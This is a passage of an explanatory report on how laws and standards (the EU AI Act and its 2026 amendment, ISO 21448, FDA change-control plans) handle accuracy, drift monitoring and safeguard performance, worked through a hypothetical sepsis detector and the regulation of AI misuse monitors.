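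Even a finished standard may not contain a minimum detection rate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommends general rules for choosing them, under which providers must show that their choices are appropriate. For robustness, it says standards should specify criteria for choosing safeguards and the conditions in which to measure them.

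The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. The entry for it from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), describes its contents as "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular uses. The entry gives January 6, 2026 as the end of the comment period and doesn't mark the draft as harmonised, so complying with the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

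The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing the late standards as one reason. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

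The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A company that markets a crack detector for reducing waste might therefore avoid the duties it would have if it marketed the detector for preventing accidents.

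Critics can fairly say that this form lets providers judge their own systems. A provider could declare only a high AUC, or only an average that hides poor performance in one ward. The word "consistently" does not clearly rule out such an average, because it could mean consistent from month to month, from ward to ward, or both.

The reply is that no single accuracy requirement suits both a hiring filter and a sepsis detector, and that a declared accuracy level gives buyers something to hold the provider to. If the provider states in the instructions that the detector catches 80% of sepsis cases and the hospital measures 60%, the provider has to explain the gap. This works best when the provider also declares the false positive and false negative rates, the decision threshold and the operating conditions. A good accuracy standard could require all of these.

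### Accepted risk and continued monitoring

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise from driving functions when nothing has broken. For example, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the detector doesn't recognise a pedestrian through spray. Engineers call circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour, such as this spray, "triggering conditions".

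The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through long test drives and simulations. The company releases the system once the evidence suggests that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, then watches for new triggering conditions while the system is in use.

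The company sets that criterion, for example at no more than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet it, the company has to test them for about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A thousand cars driven two hours a day would take 150 days. If dense fog occurs during 0.1% of that time, the test includes only 300 hours of fog. A car that fails dangerously once in every 200 hours of fog, and never otherwise, fails once per 200,000 hours overall and meets the criterion. An acceptance criterion therefore needs separate limits for rare conditions, just as an adequacy requirement does.

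Letting the company decide how much risk other road users must accept is a serious weakness, and nobody can prove that the search for unknown scenarios is complete. Defenders can reply that a fixed test requires no search for unlisted conditions, and that a written criterion at least gives a regulator or a court something specific to challenge.

The FDA has a related approach for medical devices that learn. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and their expected benefits and risks. A sepsis detector's plan might allow retraining on recent patients if, in a fresh test, the new version finds at least 80% of cases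 and raises false alarms on at most 10% of other patients. The manufacturer would not need a new review to release a version that passes.

The plan makes repair faster, but it can't cover a change that nobody anticipated. The FDA also no longer reviews each new version before patients depend on it. In return, the manufacturer has to commit to its test before seeing the results. As with any retraining, each test needs new labelled cases.

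Being allowed to retrain a detector is also different from being required to check whether it needs retraining. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how to detect, assess and reduce changes in the performance of AI devices over time. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request imposed no duties and didn't commit the FDA to a later rule, and it isn't clear what the agency has done with the comments.

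### One sepsis detector under each form

Suppose that a sepsis detector, when first released, finds 80% of cases and raises false alarms on 10% of patients without sepsis. A year later, the hospital's laboratory changes its equipment. Septic patients now get lower scores, so detection falls to 60%, while the false alarm rate stays the same. In a hospital with 10,000 stays a year, 500 of them with sepsis, missed cases rise from 100 to 200 a year. Total alarms fall only from 1,350 to 1,250, about two fewer a week, so staff are unlikely to notice.

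No single product falls under all of these rules, so the table applies each form to this detector as if it did.

| Form | Would the required procedure reveal the loss? | Who would have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | No | Nobody, until the manufacturer learns of the problem another way |
| Comparison with a reference | Only if someone repeats the trial | Nobody, unless the approval required a repeat |
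| Article 15 and related duties | Yes, if monitoring includes missed cases | The provider |
| Monitoring as in ISO 21448 | Yes, if monitoring includes missed cases | The company, as far as it has committed to the standard |
| FDA change-control plan | Not by itself | The manufacturer, if the plan or another rule requires it |

A fixed test would miss this failure because its inputs don't change. If the regulator tested the detector on stored patient records from the old laboratory equipment, the detector would still find 80% of those cases. For cars, US law also requires a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect to recall the affected cars, even if they passed every test when new, but this depends on someone discovering the defect.

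The EU rules assign responsibilities most clearly. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The hospital must monitor the system as the instructions describe and inform the provider if it finds a risk. A provider with reason to think the system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. But if the hospital counts only alarms, both could follow their procedures and still miss the problem.

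Checking for missed cases would reveal a doubled miss rate fairly soon. This hospital has nearly ten sepsis cases a week, so staff could collect 45 in about five weeks if they identified every case, including those without an alarm. A test on those 45 cases has about a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, with about a 5% chance of a false warning. The important difference between the forms is therefore whether they require anyone to look for missed cases.

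US law requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. But when staff and the software both miss a case of sepsis, staff may see it as a difficult diagnosis rather than a device problem, so a hundred extra misses in a year could produce very few reports. Once the manufacturer learned of the problem, a change-control plan that covered new laboratory equipment would let it release a repaired version sooner.

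### Rules for monitors of AI systems

None of these laws or standards sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for monitors of AI systems. Aircraft inspectors have the 90/95 rule, but developers of misuse monitors choose their own numbers, as Google DeepMind's team did when it decided how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act usually won't apply to a monitor on a general chat service, because such a monitor isn't normally a high-risk system. The article could matter indirectly if a provider relied on a monitor to keep a high-risk system at its declared level of accuracy. According to the JRC brief, the Commission's request for standards also leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A separate code of practice covers those models, but it is voluntary.

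The 2026 amendment comes closest to setting a legal performance requirement for misuse monitors. It bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to The National Law Review, it applies from December 2, 2026.

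The European Parliament and Council list content classifiers, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output they target or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers must consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards and correct misuse they observe or others report. The rule therefore addresses evasion after release, which a single test before release can't do.

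"Sufficiently" still has no numerical threshold. If a regulator decided that safeguards must stop 99% of attempts, a provider could show this with 95% confidence by stopping 299 independent attempts out of 299. The regulator would also have to decide who writes the test attempts and how often to replace those attempts. A limit on false alarms would need a separate test on harmless requests, including those involving medical images and other lawful nudity, which the ban doesn't cover.
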